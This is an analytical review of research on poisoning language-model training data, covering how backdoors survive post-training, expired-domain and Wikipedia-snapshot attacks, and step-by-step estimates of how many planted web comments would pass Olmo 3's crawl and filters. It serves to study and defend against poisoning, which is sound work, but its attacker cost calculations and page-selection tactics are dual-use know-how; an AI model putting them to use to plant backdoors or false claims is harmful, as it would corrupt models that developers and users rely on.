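The form of the poison also affects whether it survives. Hu's successful documents stated the rule in ordinary prose. With the file-path trigger in the 4-billion-parameter agent, prose had a success rate of 92.7%, compared with 3.2% for sample conversations showing the behaviour. Hu and colleagues suggest that prose teaches the model something it treats as a fact, whereas a sample conversation teaches a way of responding that later conversations can overwrite. Graf's poison was all in question-and-answer form, which Hu's results suggest is easier to overwrite. Removing the labels that marked the questions and answers did not make it last longer. At a 0.1% poisoning rate, the surviving effect of the unlabelled version fell from 9.0 points in the smallest model to −0.3 in the largest.

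Hu's documents were also far more varied. The team generated them from thousands of combinations of topic and style, and a rate of 0.1% corresponds to about 500,000 documents. Graf's team used 40 short texts for each pair of companies, so each text would have had to appear roughly 26,000 times for the poison to make up 0.1% of the largest model's corpus. A preference learned from so few texts may be less durable than one learned from many contexts, but neither team tested this.

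The studies also tested different model sizes. Graf's largest model was smaller than Hu's middle one, so the two overlap only between about 0.6 and 1.3 billion parameters. Hu's smallest model was trained on about 167 tokens per parameter and the largest on 25, while all of Graf's were trained on about 40. Any trend in either study comes from very small models and may not continue among larger ones.

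Finally, the two teams measured different things. Before fine-tuning, Graf's team tested each model in the same format as the poison. Afterwards, it used the format of the post-training conversations, and that switch could explain some of the apparent fading. Learning the conversation format had the opposite effect on Hu's backdoor, making the planted behaviour appear.

Neither team varied the length of post-training, so their results cannot show whether longer post-training would have erased the agent backdoor. Other experiments suggest that more training does not always remove backdoors. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) tracked ordinary backdoors through clean fine-tuning and 150 steps of reinforcement learning. At the end, they still worked in 44% of tests on an agent with 7 billion parameters and 55% on one with 3 billion. Reinforcement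 learning preserved much of what had survived fine-tuning, and in one setting the success rate in the larger agent rose from 51% to 70%. The higher final success rate in the smaller agent is another reason to doubt that size has one consistent effect.

### How quickly does clean training erode a backdoor?

Souly and colleagues planted the German-switching backdoor with five batches of poison near the end of pretraining, then continued pretraining on clean data. The attack success rate fell slowly, approximately with the logarithm of the number of clean steps. Under such a pattern, going from 100 to 1,000 clean steps weakens the backdoor about as much as going from 10 to 100. It is therefore hard to predict from the early decline how long it would take to remove the backdoor completely.

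How quickly a backdoor fades at first also doesn't always predict how strong it will be later. The team planted backdoors with different mixtures of poisoned and clean text, and one weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps.

Corpus size could affect whether a backdoor survives, even if the number of documents needed to plant it is constant. With the same number of poisoned documents, a backdoor in a larger corpus would have to survive longer clean stretches between them and after the last one. If 250 poisoned documents are scattered at random, the final clean stretch averages 1/251 of the corpus. That is about a billion tokens in the largest corpus Souly's team used for its gibberish experiment, and about 40 billion in a corpus of 10 trillion. For comparison, 1,700 steps of clean Pythia training use about 3.6 billion tokens. If erosion really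 is logarithmic, however, a stretch forty times as long would do much less than forty times the damage.

Training aimed directly at the unwanted behaviour works far faster. Souly and colleagues simulated safety training for their German-switching backdoor by teaching models to answer German questions in English. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, 100 examples cut the attack success rate to below 30%. For the Pythia model, 2,000 examples cut it almost to zero. The developer does not need to know the trigger but must guess what kind of behaviour the attacker planted. Guessing is easy for harmful answers, which developers train against anyway, but much harder for an unusual command or a slight preference for one company.

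Enough clean fine-tuning can also remove a backdoor, even when that isn't its purpose. In the Llama experiments with poison at the start, 100,000 harmless examples reduced the attack success rate almost to zero. But *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* found that, across a range of agent backdoors, later fine-tuning erased some, partly removed others and left some intact.

Post-training can even reverse an influence from pretraining. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) added synthetic documents about AI systems to the training data of 6.9-billion-parameter models, so that they made up about 1% of the text. They then measured how often each model chose a badly behaved action over a well-behaved one. Documents about badly behaved AI raised the share of bad choices from 45% to 51%, and documents about well-behaved AI lowered it to 9%. After fine-tuning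 on 2.15 million conversations and preference training, the benefit of the good examples remained, but the model trained on the extra bad examples now behaved better than the one trained on neither set.

The team suggests that post-training may suppress a bad behaviour more easily if the model saw more of it early on. This was not a poisoning experiment, and the documents made up a much larger share of the data than an attacker could expect to control. The team also reports that some other ways of adding bad examples made the finished model worse. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that post-training only shrinks whatever pretraining adds.

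### Midtraining and the largest models

Hu and colleagues left out midtraining, the late stage that gives high-quality text more weight, and say its effect on poison is unknown. Tice and colleagues added their good examples only in midtraining, the last 10% of training before post-training, and still got most of the benefit of adding them throughout. A few poisoned documents that pass for high-quality text might therefore help an attacker more than many in the main corpus, but this is an inference from good examples rather than poisoned ones.

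Hu and colleagues expect the largest commercial models to be at least as vulnerable as their 4-billion-parameter agent. Their results make this plausible for similar backdoors, but it extrapolates far beyond the sizes they tested. A model with 400 billion parameters would be 100 times the size of their largest, and their models span less than a sevenfold range. Its developer would probably also use much more reinforcement learning than 200 command-line tasks. Souly and colleagues, who trained the largest models from scratch, did not test whether their gibberish backdoor would survive realistic post-training. The experiments with the largest corpora therefore tested only whether a backdoor could be planted, and the most thorough test of survival used at most 100 billion tokens.

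## Does a larger corpus give an attacker more ways in?

Souly and colleagues argue that growth makes poisoning easier, assuming that the attack surface grows in proportion to the corpus. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which sums up a US government research programme on backdoors, also links the danger to training data from increasingly scattered sources. Neither work measured how the number of places where outsiders can add content changes with corpus size.

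### Where outsiders can write

The most direct way for an attacker to put text on the web is to publish a website, where they control every word. But Common Crawl ranks sites by how central they are in the web's network of links and limits the number of pages it fetches from each, as Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano (2026), who work there, explain in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*. A new site that nobody links to is therefore at a disadvantage. An attacker may avoid this by buying an expired domain, a web address whose owner has stopped paying for it, because any links to the old site still lead there.

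Attackers can also add text to sites that other people own. Wikipedia lets almost anyone edit, but volunteers undo most vandalism quickly, and Graf and colleagues put it at only 0.067% of the documents in the Olmo 3 data. Comment sections and forums are much more common, appearing on about 3% of the pages that Graf and colleagues sampled. Advertisements also place a stranger's text on other people's pages, but they turned out not to work for poisoning, because an ad's text loads only when a browser runs the page's scripts, and Common Crawl saves pages without running them.

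Anyone can also publish code on GitHub, the largest public site for it, and code from there supplied 6.9% of the tokens in the Olmo 3 mix. Developers also download ready-made datasets from sites such as Hugging Face, where anyone can upload one. An attacker with a stolen password or access key could instead alter somebody else's code or data. Ayrey (2026), in *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets*, reports that his company found 221,303 working credentials in Hugging Face's public datasets, including 223 that gave full write access to GitHub repositories and 237 that gave write access on Hugging Face itself. The company sells software for finding such leaks, so it has an interest in making them look serious, but it did check that the credentials worked.

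Text typed into a chatbot can evidently reach training data too. Somebody had pasted one leaked key into a chatbot, the conversation ended up in a public collection of chats, and the scan found about 18 copies.

### Poisoning a list of links

Carlini and colleagues published the founding study of attackers' access to training data in 2023. They began with image collections, many of which are too large or too legally risky to distribute directly, so their makers publish a list of web addresses with a caption for each image. Users then download the images themselves, sometimes years later. In split-view poisoning, an attacker changes the content at an address after the maker has listed it, so users download something different from what the maker saw. An attacker can do this just by buying listed domains that have expired.

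In 2022, the team examined ten collections and found that between 0.29% and 6.5% of the images in each were on expired domains. Older collections tended to have more. In every collection, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the images for no more than $60 a year. For LAION-400M, which lists 408 million images, that is about 41,000 images at a cost of at most about 0.15 cents each. Even a brand-new collection was vulnerable, because it had taken almost a year to assemble and some of the domains had expired in the meantime.

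To find out whether anyone still downloaded these collections, the team bought six expired domains from each and logged the visits. It counted more than 800 downloads that it could have poisoned. It also trained an image model on a private copy of LAION-400M in which it had replaced 1,000 images (0.00025% of the collection) for each error it wanted to cause. The model mislabelled the chosen image as planned in 60% of cases, and a similar attack made a safety filter flag a harmless image in 90% of cases. The team searched two of the collections for signs that anyone had already used this method and found none.

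### An edit timed to a snapshot

Carlini and colleagues' other attack, frontrunning, targets collections that copy a site at predictable times. Wikipedia, for example, discourages crawlers and publishes regular snapshots of its articles, which developers use for training. If someone makes a malicious edit just before a snapshot, the edit stays in that copy even if a volunteer removes it from the live site minutes later.

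The timing has to be right, because an early edit may be undone before the snapshot and a late one misses it. For each article, the team estimated the chance of success as

(chance that nobody has undone the edit by the time of the snapshot) × (1 if the edit comes before the snapshot, 0 if it comes after)

and averaged this over all articles, using 18 months of editing records. At the best timing, the result was 6.5% of English Wikipedia. For the other languages it ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller encyclopedias take less time to copy, which makes the timing easier to predict.

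The team made no edits and expects no real attacker to reach 6.5%, because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and blocks abusive users. But the estimate assumes only one attempt per article, and an attacker targeting a particular article could try again.

### What has changed since

The remedy for split-view poisoning is to publish a cryptographic hash of each image, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes at all. Carlini and colleagues contacted the makers of the ten collections, who then added hashes to six of them. The team also added an option to check hashes to the most popular download tool. But strict checking discards many harmless images. In one collection of 3.3 million, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million were unchanged. Many people prefer the larger collection, so LAION-400M made the hashes optional. Three collections released after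 the first version of the study had no hashes.

For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues proposed copying articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back for a day to include volunteers' corrections. A one-day delay would raise the share of malicious edits caught from about 50% to 90%. Researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness, but the paper does not report that the foundation changed its procedure.

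Split-view poisoning is a smaller problem for text corpora. Common Crawl stores the pages themselves, and Ettinger and colleagues released the text of their corpus rather than a list of links, so nobody can alter a document after it is collected. Someone who buys an expired domain can still influence the next crawl, but only if the crawler returns and the text passes the filters. The Olmo 3 team's copy of Wikipedia dates from March 2023, so no later edit can get in through it. These attacks were cheap and almost certain to work because they exploited the way particular datasets were distributed; the size of the datasets mattered little.

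### How much have corpora grown?

Text corpora have become much larger. The Pile, an open corpus from 2020, contains about 383 billion tokens, and Dolma 1.7, from 2024, contains 2.6 trillion (*Who Put the I in AI?*, 2026). *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) introduced a corpus of 15 trillion tokens taken from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. That corpus has since grown to more than 18.5 trillion tokens (*Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling*, 2026). RedPajama-v2, the largest of these open corpora, has about 30 trillion (*UltraX*, 2026).

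The corpus sizes that developers report have risen too. SmolLM3, a small open model, trained on 8 trillion tokens in its first stage and 3.2 trillion in later ones, according to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026). Ettinger and colleagues write that Alibaba's Qwen 3 trained on about six times as many tokens as Olmo 3. That is roughly 35 trillion tokens for Qwen 3, or about 90 times the size of the Pile.

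Common Crawl's individual crawls have not grown in the same way. Common Crawl announced a crawl of about 2 billion pages in 2013 and one of more than 3.25 billion in October 2016. In January 2020, it reported 3.1 billion pages, 960 million of them at addresses it had never visited before. *July 2025 Crawl and Web Graphs* (Vaughan, 2025) reports 2.42 billion pages, 763 million of them at new addresses, from 39 million registered domains. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.14 billion pages from 33.1 million domains. The latest crawl Common Crawl lists, from November 2026, has 2.2 billion pages.

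Between July 2025 and August 2026, the number of domains in a crawl fell by 15%, so the growth of corpora has not come from each crawl reaching more sites. The fall does not mean that the web is shrinking, because Common Crawl describes each crawl as a sample and attributes changes in size to the supply of starting addresses, the schedule for revisiting pages and technical problems.

### Growth by adding snapshots

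Much of the growth has come from combining many crawls. Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano studied how quickly this adds anything new. In the simplest version of their model, a share α of all domains survives from one crawl to the next, new domains replace the rest, and each crawl visits a share c of the domains available. After many crawls, the fraction of each crawl that no earlier one contained settles at

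(1 − α) / (1 − α × (1 − c))

The team puts c at about 0.78 for Common Crawl. If 95% of domains remained from one crawl to the next (an invented figure), about 6% of the domains in each later crawl would be new, and 100 crawls together would contain only about 7.5 times as many domains as one. Real crawls are less uniform. The data from 2020 to 2025 fit better if about 40% of domains are always present, and so add nothing new after the first crawl, while the others come and go.

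Even this overstates the growth for an attacker who starts planting text now. Nobody can change the copy of a page that Common Crawl archived in 2015, so adding old snapshots gives the attacker no new places to plant text. Those snapshots can contain poisoned text only if someone planted it before the pages were archived. The Olmo 3 team's snapshots all date from before 2025, so text planted in 2026 could not get into any of them.

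Future snapshots do help the attacker, because each one is another chance for the crawler to fetch a planted page. If each crawl has a 5% chance of fetching it, the chance that at least one of twelve crawls does so is

1 − 0.95¹² = 46%.

This assumes that the chances are independent and constant, which is only roughly true. Common Crawl (2026) explains that it crawls unchanging pages less and less often so that it can concentrate on new and frequently changing ones.

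Deduplication removes the extra copies when a crawler visits the same poisoned page repeatedly, so repeat visits do not add more poison to the corpus. When several documents are nearly identical, the Olmo 3 pipeline keeps only the most recently crawled one. An attacker who slightly alters an established page could therefore replace the clean version with a poisoned one, which makes expired domains and editable pages slightly more useful to attackers than new sites.

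### Other ways to enlarge a corpus

The attack-surface argument applies directly only when a corpus grows by adding new sites or new kinds of document. For Olmo 3, the Allen Institute ran a separate crawl, mostly of academic sites and paper repositories, that collected 238 million PDFs. After filtering, PDFs made up 13.6% of the training mix. Anyone who can place a PDF on such a site has a way in that they would not have if the corpus contained only ordinary web pages.

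Adding languages to a corpus has a similar effect, although the crawler may already have been visiting the sites. FineWeb-2 comes from the same 96 snapshots as the original FineWeb but covers more than 1,000 languages and adds about 5 billion documents and 3 trillion tokens, according to *EngGPT2* (2026). Graf and colleagues warn that an attacker could more easily saturate a language with little text online. Adding languages may therefore expose speakers of smaller languages most, especially to false claims, because the corpus contains fewer true claims to counter them.

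A developer can also get a larger corpus by loosening the filters. FineWeb-Edu, a version of FineWeb restricted to educational text, has 1.3 trillion tokens, while the full FineWeb has 15 trillion from the same crawls. Choosing the full version would give an attacker no more places to write, but text in the existing places would be more likely to survive filtering. Looser filters open a new entry point only if the stricter ones rejected almost all pages of some kind.

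Training on the same text several times adds no entry points either, but it can increase the effect of each planted text. On average, the Olmo 3 mix repeats its GitHub code about three times and its mathematical web pages about four and a half times, while the best general web pages appear up to seven times. If repeated documents work as well as separate ones, 36 planted texts in the top group would have the effect of about 250. The difficulty for the attacker is getting texts into that group, which in the Olmo 3 team's illustration is the best-scoring 5% on a subject.

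The size of a corpus alone is a poor measure of its attack surface, because doubling the number of tokens can double the number of places where an attacker can write text, or leave that number unchanged.

### The cheapest way in

Even when growth adds entry points, an attacker who needs a few hundred documents will use only the cheapest of them. Suppose getting one document into the corpus costs $10 through comments, including failed attempts, and $40 through the attacker's own websites. Suppose also that comments can supply at most 1,000 documents before moderators notice, while websites have no limit. The table shows how changes to the corpus affect the total cost (all the numbers are invented).

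| Corpus | 250 documents | 10,000 documents |
|---|---|---|
| Original corpus | $2,500 | $370,000 |
| Comments can supply ten times as many documents | $2,500 | $100,000 |
| A new kind of site, at $25 per document | $2,500 | $235,000 |
| A new kind of site, at $4 for up to 100 documents | $1,900 | $366,400 |
| Comments closed to outsiders | $10,000 | $400,000 |
| Comments closed, but the $25 sites available | $6,250 | $250,000 |

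The attacker who needs 250 documents gains nothing from ten times as many places to comment, because the original corpus already had more than enough. Real corpora are also far larger than the attack requires. The Olmo 3 team started with 6.67 million articles from Wikipedia and Wikibooks, so 250 documents would be less than 0.004% of that one source.

An attacker who needs 10,000 documents saves a lot of money in the larger corpus, because the smaller one runs out of cheap places to put them. But attackers who need that many often have a goal, such as general sabotage, that requires a fixed share of the corpus. If the corpus grew tenfold, they would need 100,000 documents, which would cost $3.7 million, ten times the original total. For them, a proportionally larger attack surface only keeps the price per document from rising.

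The argument for growth is stronger if sites of the same kind vary in cost, because a larger collection is more likely to include some exceptionally cheap ones. Suppose the cost of placing one document varies evenly from zero to $100 across N sites, and the attacker places one document on each of the k cheapest. The expected total is

100 × k × (k + 1) / (2 × (N + 1))

With k = 250, this comes to $3.14 for a million sites and $0.31 for ten million. The cost falls tenfold when the corpus grows tenfold, as Souly and colleagues' argument requires. But the saving is less than three dollars, and it assumes that the best sites cost almost nothing to find and use. If every document also costs at least five cents to write and post, the totals are at least $15.64 and $12.81, and a tenfold larger corpus saves at most 18%. Growth can help an attacker a great deal when good entry points are scarce, but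 much less when there are already millions.

Extra entry points can also give an attacker a fallback. In the last two rows of the table, the $25 sites save the attacker nothing while comments are open, but they save $3,750 once site owners close the comments. A defender who wants to raise the attacker's costs has to deal with every cheap route, and a corpus with more kinds of source has more of them. This seems to me a better argument for the danger of large corpora than the number of pages, but it applies only if the larger corpus also has more kinds of source.

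A wider choice of sites also lets the attacker spread the poisoned documents across more of them. If all 250 are on one site, a defender can remove them with a single blocklist entry, but if they are on different sites, the defender has to find each one separately. Here too, though, there are already far more sites than the attacker needs. The August 2026 crawl covered 33.1 million registered domains, about 130,000 for each poisoned document.

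### Will public web corpora keep growing?

The argument also assumes that future corpora will contain more and more text from the open web. FineWeb grew by about a quarter between 2024 and 2026, far more slowly than corpora grew in the years before. A developer who wants 35 trillion tokens would have to repeat text from FineWeb's 18.5 trillion or add other sources. At smaller scales, developers are not yet short of web text. The Olmo 3 team had 8.14 trillion tokens of cleaned web pages and used 4.51 trillion in its main mix, choosing to repeat the best pages instead of including all the others.

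Licensed books and news archives can add clean text that outsiders normally cannot edit. Some publishers are also withdrawing from open crawls, and Common Crawl publishes a list of the legal opt-out requests it has received. These withdrawals could help or hinder attackers. If professionally edited sites leave while open forums stay, the public part of a corpus could shrink, but outsiders could write to a larger share of what remains.

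Text written by language models already makes up more than half of the 100-billion-token mix that the Olmo 3 team used for midtraining, while ordinary web pages make up only about 27%. If corpora grow mainly by adding synthetic text, the total number of tokens could rise while the number of entry points stays the same. That would make general sabotage harder but do little against a backdoor with a rare trigger.

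Much synthetic text starts from web pages, so using it doesn't shut out the web entirely. Questions and answers built from posts on Reddit, a large discussion site, make up 5.9% of the midtraining mix, and others built from Wikipedia make up 3%. Graf and colleagues found that using a model to rewrite poisoned text removed the poison meant to cause gibberish or make a model repeat its instructions, but about two-thirds of the false or biased claims survived.

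## How hard is it to get a document through crawling and filtering?

An attacker who can write text in millions of places still has to get it into the corpus. Researchers have measured the probability that a document is included, p, far less often than the number of documents an attack needs, although Anthropic considers access to the corpus the attacker's main obstacle.

### Why access could be the main obstacle

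Planted text has to get past a site's owner, a crawler, the extraction software and the developer's filters. If each let it through one time in five (an invented figure), it would reach the corpus only

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.16%

of the time. Obstacles that look weak one at a time can be strong together.

Attackers also have trouble learning which attempts worked, because most developers don't publish their corpora and may release a model many months after collecting the text.

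However, a low inclusion probability protects a corpus only if attempts cost something. Someone who automates the posting and pays almost nothing per attempt may still get documents included by making many attempts.

### Following a comment into the corpus

In July 2026, Graf and colleagues estimated p for comments on web pages, using a method they call HALFLIFE. They sampled 181,857 pages from Common Crawl's December 2025 crawl and found signs of a comment section on 3.4% of them. They replaced existing comments with short questions and answers in the stored copies of pages with comments, and posted nothing online to avoid harming real sites. They then ran the edited copies through the extraction software and filters used for Olmo 3.

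Text extraction, which removes menus and other material outside a page's main content, kept 71.9% of the planted comments. The pages then had to pass Olmo 3's simple rules, its language filter and its quality classifier. The language filter kept a page only if it contained at least two very common English words and a classifier gave at least a 65% probability that the page was in English. Deduplication did not change the result.

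| Stage | Share that passes | Share of all sampled pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Extraction keeps the comment | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| Page passes the simple rules | 28.8% | 0.70% |
| Page passes the language filter | 40.4% | 0.28% |
| Page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 0.13% |

So p is about 0.13% for a page picked at random from the crawl. An attacker who wants 250 poisoned documents in the corpus would have to try

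250 / 0.0013 ≈ 190,000 pages.

Graf and colleagues allow for a lower probability of inclusion than they measured and estimate that an attacker would need 100,000 to a million pages, which they consider feasible with automated commenting.

But most of those 190,000 pages have no comment section, so the attacker can't attempt anything there and loses only the time it takes to check. If the attacker tries only pages known to accept comments, the 3.4% drops out and p rises to

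0.719 × 0.288 × 0.404 × 0.471 = 3.94%.

The attacker then needs 250 / 0.0394, or about 6,300 comments. Graf and colleagues don't give this figure, but it follows from theirs. It is a better guide to the attacker's effort because it counts only pages where the attacker has to write something.

Whether a comment survived seems to have depended mostly on the page around it. The filters score whole pages, and a comment of a few dozen words barely changes the score. After extraction, 5.5% of pages with planted comments passed all the filters, compared with 7.2% of pages with their original comments, a difference the team did not consider significant. The team also had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, revise planted comments over several rounds, using feedback about which ones had passed, but survival did not significantly improve. None of the filters is designed to detect poison or check whether a text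 is true, and one of the comments that passed claimed that gravity does not exist in Australia.

Attackers therefore gain more from choosing pages well than from improving the text they post. For example, the language filter removes 60% of the pages that reach it, but attackers can see a page's language and comment only on English pages. If the other filters removed English pages at the same rate as other pages, an attacker who did this would need only about 2,600 comments.

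An attacker would also have plenty of pages to comment on. Common Crawl reports 2.16 billion pages for the December 2025 crawl, so about 73 million of them would have comments. Commenting on all of these is the most an attacker could do, and it would put about 2.9 million poisoned documents into the corpus, or 0.13% of Common Crawl's pages. Graf and colleagues point out that this is more than Wikipedia's share of the Olmo 3 data. But an attacker who needs 250 documents would use less than a ten-thousandth of the 2.9 million.

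### Adverts and rewritten text

The same method produced a very different result for adverts. Graf and colleagues found more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 Common Crawl pages, but none contained a text advert. About 93% were empty placeholders, and almost all the rest could not be classified.

The team also visited 10,000 pages with a browser that runs scripts. Most of the advert slots then filled, but 76% of them displayed the advert in a separate frame, whose contents are not part of the page's own text. Text appeared directly in 5.6% of slots, but it was either Google's automatic topic suggestions or stray computer code, and advertisers had written none of it. So p is close to zero for adverts however many pages carry them, even if the crawler runs scripts.

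Some developers add another obstacle by having a language model rewrite web pages in a cleaner style. To test this, the team planted four kinds of poison in pages that had already passed the filters, then used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

| Kind of poison | What the team looked for afterwards | Share of documents where it survived |
|---|---|---|
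| Gibberish after a trigger | Trigger and random characters | 1.2% |
| Repeating the instructions | The exact repetition | 1.0% |
| Complying with harmful requests | Trigger string | 6.7% |
| Complying with harmful requests | Content of the harmful answer | 70.0% |
| Preferring one company to another | The claim | 65.3% |

This creates a trade-off between n and p. A backdoor with a rare trigger may need few documents, but a rewriting model tends to drop or correct odd strings. A false claim in fluent prose usually survives, but it may need many more documents if the subject is well covered. If a developer rewrote every page, the attacker would need about 530,000 comments to get 250 gibberish documents into the corpus, compared with about 9,700 for 250 false claims. In practice, developers rewrite only part of their data, which weakens the protection. Hu and colleagues used prose documents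 to plant a backdoor triggered by file paths. Such documents might avoid this trade-off because neither the trigger nor the text around it looks strange, but nobody has tested whether they survive rewriting.

### What the estimate leaves out

HALFLIFE assumes that every page with comments would accept another one. The team was able to post comments on its own test site, which ran WordPress, the software behind 85% of the pages with comments. But that site had default settings and no moderator, whereas many real site owners use spam filters or approve each comment by hand. If only one comment in ten stayed up until the crawler came, the attacker would need about 63,000 comments instead of 6,300.

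Many sites also require an account to comment. In a larger count covering 100 of the crawl's files, only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comment software, or 23%, let people post without one. This count is hard to reconcile with the 3.4%. Common Crawl usually splits a crawl into 100,000 files, which would mean about 21,600 pages per file, so 372,883 pages would be about 17% of the pages in 100 files. Graf and colleagues don't explain the gap. The larger count may include pages with comment software but no comments. The uncertainty affects the figure of 190,000 random pages, but not the 6,300 for pages known to accept comments.

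All the survival figures come from one open pipeline. Common Crawl supplied 97% of the documents available for the Olmo 3 corpus, but the leading companies also run their own crawlers and keep their filters secret. For this attack, p would be zero at a company that removes comment sections before training, but could be higher than the Allen Institute's at a company with looser filters.

It is also misleading to combine the 250 documents from Souly and colleagues' experiment with the inclusion probability for comments, as both calculations above do. The gibberish documents averaged 1,680 tokens, while the planted comments averaged 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens. So 250 comments contain about 12,500 tokens, only 3% of the 420,000 in the successful attack. Matching that total would take 8,400 comments in the corpus and

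8,400 / 0.0394 ≈ 213,000

attempts on pages known to accept comments. This may be too pessimistic, because the number of separate documents could matter more than their length. It may also be too optimistic, because the planted comments were fluent English, and random characters could push a page past the filters' limits on symbols.

The planted comments were meant to change a model's preferences between companies, and nobody has shown that 250 documents are enough to do that. In the team's own training runs, the smallest dose for its largest model was about 520,000 tokens, and only a slight effect remained after fine-tuning. That is roughly 10,000 comments of this length, and getting them into the corpus would take about 260,000 attempts.

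### How Common Crawl chooses pages

HALFLIFE also starts from pages that Common Crawl had already fetched. An attacker with a new page first has to get the crawler to visit it. Sebastian Nagel, an engineer at Common Crawl, wrote in a mailing-list reply to Stegrell (2023), in *Mixture of questions*, that Common Crawl finds addresses through links on public pages and through sitemaps, which are lists of pages that site owners publish. Its database includes addresses that the crawler has never tried to fetch. The crawler skips addresses that score below a threshold, according to another thread on the list, *Questions about using Common Crawl for another Hugging Face project*. In a reply to Allison (2024), in *URL seeds?*, Nagel wrote that a domain's centrality determines how many of its pages the crawler samples.

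The measure of centrality is called harmonic centrality. For a site v, it is

H(v) = sum of 1 / d over all other sites,

where d is the number of links someone must follow to get from the other site to v. A site that links directly to v contributes 1, a site two links away contributes 1/2, and a site with no path to v contributes nothing.

Suppose an attacker sets up 1,000 fake sites that all link to a new one, and no real site links to any of them. The new site scores 1,000. Now suppose that 100,000 sites link directly to a popular site and another million are two links away, which gives the popular site a score of 600,000. If it links to the new site just once, the new site scores

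1 + 100,000 / 2 + 1,000,000 / 3 ≈ 383,000.

These numbers are invented, but they show why Common Crawl considers this measure harder to manipulate with artificial links than Google's PageRank. They also show how much a single good link can help a site's rank. An attacker who posts on an established site doesn't need such a link, because the text benefits from the site's existing rank.

Common Crawl is fairly selective. Its link data for June to August 2026 covered 119.7 million domains, but the August crawl fetched pages from only 33.1 million. Many of the others may no longer exist, so the ratio is not a reliable estimate of a new site's chances of being crawled. Coverage within a site is partial too. Search Engine Journal's *Common Crawl Published A Manual For Being Visible To AI* reports that the July 2026 crawl captured 42 of the 97 pages on the site of its author, a marketing consultant,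 and that one article appeared in only one of the last twelve crawls.

For comments, the important question is whether the crawler will return to a page it has already visited. Because Common Crawl seldom revisits unchanging pages, a comment on an old article could wait a long time. Paris and colleagues did not estimate return rates for individual pages in Common Crawl, but they did for the German Academic Web, an archive that recorded university sites about twice a year. In their model, the share of one crawl's pages that appear again in the next is

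κ + (1 − κ) × c × α

where κ is the share of pages that are always present and always fetched, α is the share of the other pages that survive to the next crawl, and c is the share of those that the crawler fetches (so c is not a cost here). With their estimates of κ = 0.06, α = 0.62 and c = 0.51, it comes to about 36%. If pages with comments behaved the same way, the 6,300 comments would become about 18,000 for an attacker relying on the next crawl alone, and fewer for one who could wait for several.

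### Sites that turn crawlers away

Site owners can also ask crawlers to stay out, usually with robots.txt, a public file that lists which crawlers may visit which pages. Some crawlers ignore the file or never read it, but Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, obeys it. According to Search Engine Journal, about 492,000 sites mention CCBot in this file, and about 95% of those mentions block it.

Some kinds of site block crawlers much more often than others. IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, from a standards body for the news industry, reports that 41.3% of the sites it checks block CCBot. Zyte's *State of Web Access 2026* (2026) covers 11,100 landing pages and finds that 12.7% of sites block AI crawlers by name, while another 27.2% block all automated visitors. Zyte sells web-scraping services, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. The roughly 467,000 sites that block CCBot by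 name would equal only about 1.4% of the domains in a recent crawl. Surveys of prominent sites therefore overstate how much of the web is closed to Common Crawl, though they may give a good estimate of how much professionally edited text it has lost.

Some site owners never chose to block crawlers. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for millions of websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default on new domains in July 2025, according to Search Engine Journal. It has also supplied a robots.txt file for 3.8 million domains that didn't have one. Burns (2026), who works for Common Crawl, warns site owners in *Introducing the AI Visibility Audit* that the default settings of hosting networks and firewalls now silently block the crawlers that collect training data.

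In 2025, Cloudflare reported that GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler, had visited 28.97% of the sites on Cloudflare's network, down from 35.46% a year earlier, as more customers blocked it. Since 15 September 2026, Cloudflare's default settings for new domains have blocked training crawlers on pages that display adverts (Cloudflare, 2026). That month, Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) described controls, based on a model shared with Apple, Google and Microsoft, that let site owners refuse AI training and still appear in search results. Owners therefore have one less reason to let such crawlers in.

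Blocking protects a corpus less than these figures suggest, because an attacker can see most of the blocking and avoid it. Anyone can read a site's robots.txt file, and Common Crawl publishes an index of the pages it has fetched. Blocking makes a randomly chosen page less likely to be included, but it doesn't affect a page on a site that still admits the crawler. Graf and colleagues sampled pages that Common Crawl had fetched, so their figures already exclude sites that were blocking it in December 2025. More blocking since then would leave the attacker fewer sites to choose from, but would not make a comment on the remaining sites less likely to get through.

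The advertising rule may skew collection towards the pages that are easiest to poison, because commercial publishers usually carry adverts and employ editors, while many small forums and personal blogs do neither. No one has measured whether this happens.

### Does planted text get in more easily as corpora grow?

The difficulty depends on how the developer enlarges the corpus, and filters have the clearest effect. The table starts from the 3.94% chance that a comment gets through on a page known to accept comments, and changes one thing at a time.

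| Change to the pipeline | Chance per comment | Comments needed for 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 3.94% | 6,300 |
| Developer drops the quality filter | 8.37% | 3,000 |
| Quality filter passes 10% of pages instead of 47.1% | 0.84% | 30,000 |
| Developer rewrites every page (false claims) | 2.57% | 9,700 |
| Developer rewrites every page (gibberish) | 0.05% | 530,000 |

Growth most clearly helps the attacker when it comes from dropping the quality filter. This roughly doubles the number of pages the developer keeps and also doubles p, the chance that a poisoned document gets into the corpus. The attacker's effort then falls by half if the attack needs a fixed number of documents. If it needs a fixed share of the corpus, the number of documents required, n, doubles as well, so the effort stays the same.

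The difference between real corpora could be much larger. FineWeb has about 11.5 times as many tokens as FineWeb-Edu, its educational subset. If comments survived the extra filtering as often as the average token, a planted comment would be about 11.5 times as likely to end up in FineWeb. But comments may survive at a different rate, because pages with comment sections may differ from the average page.

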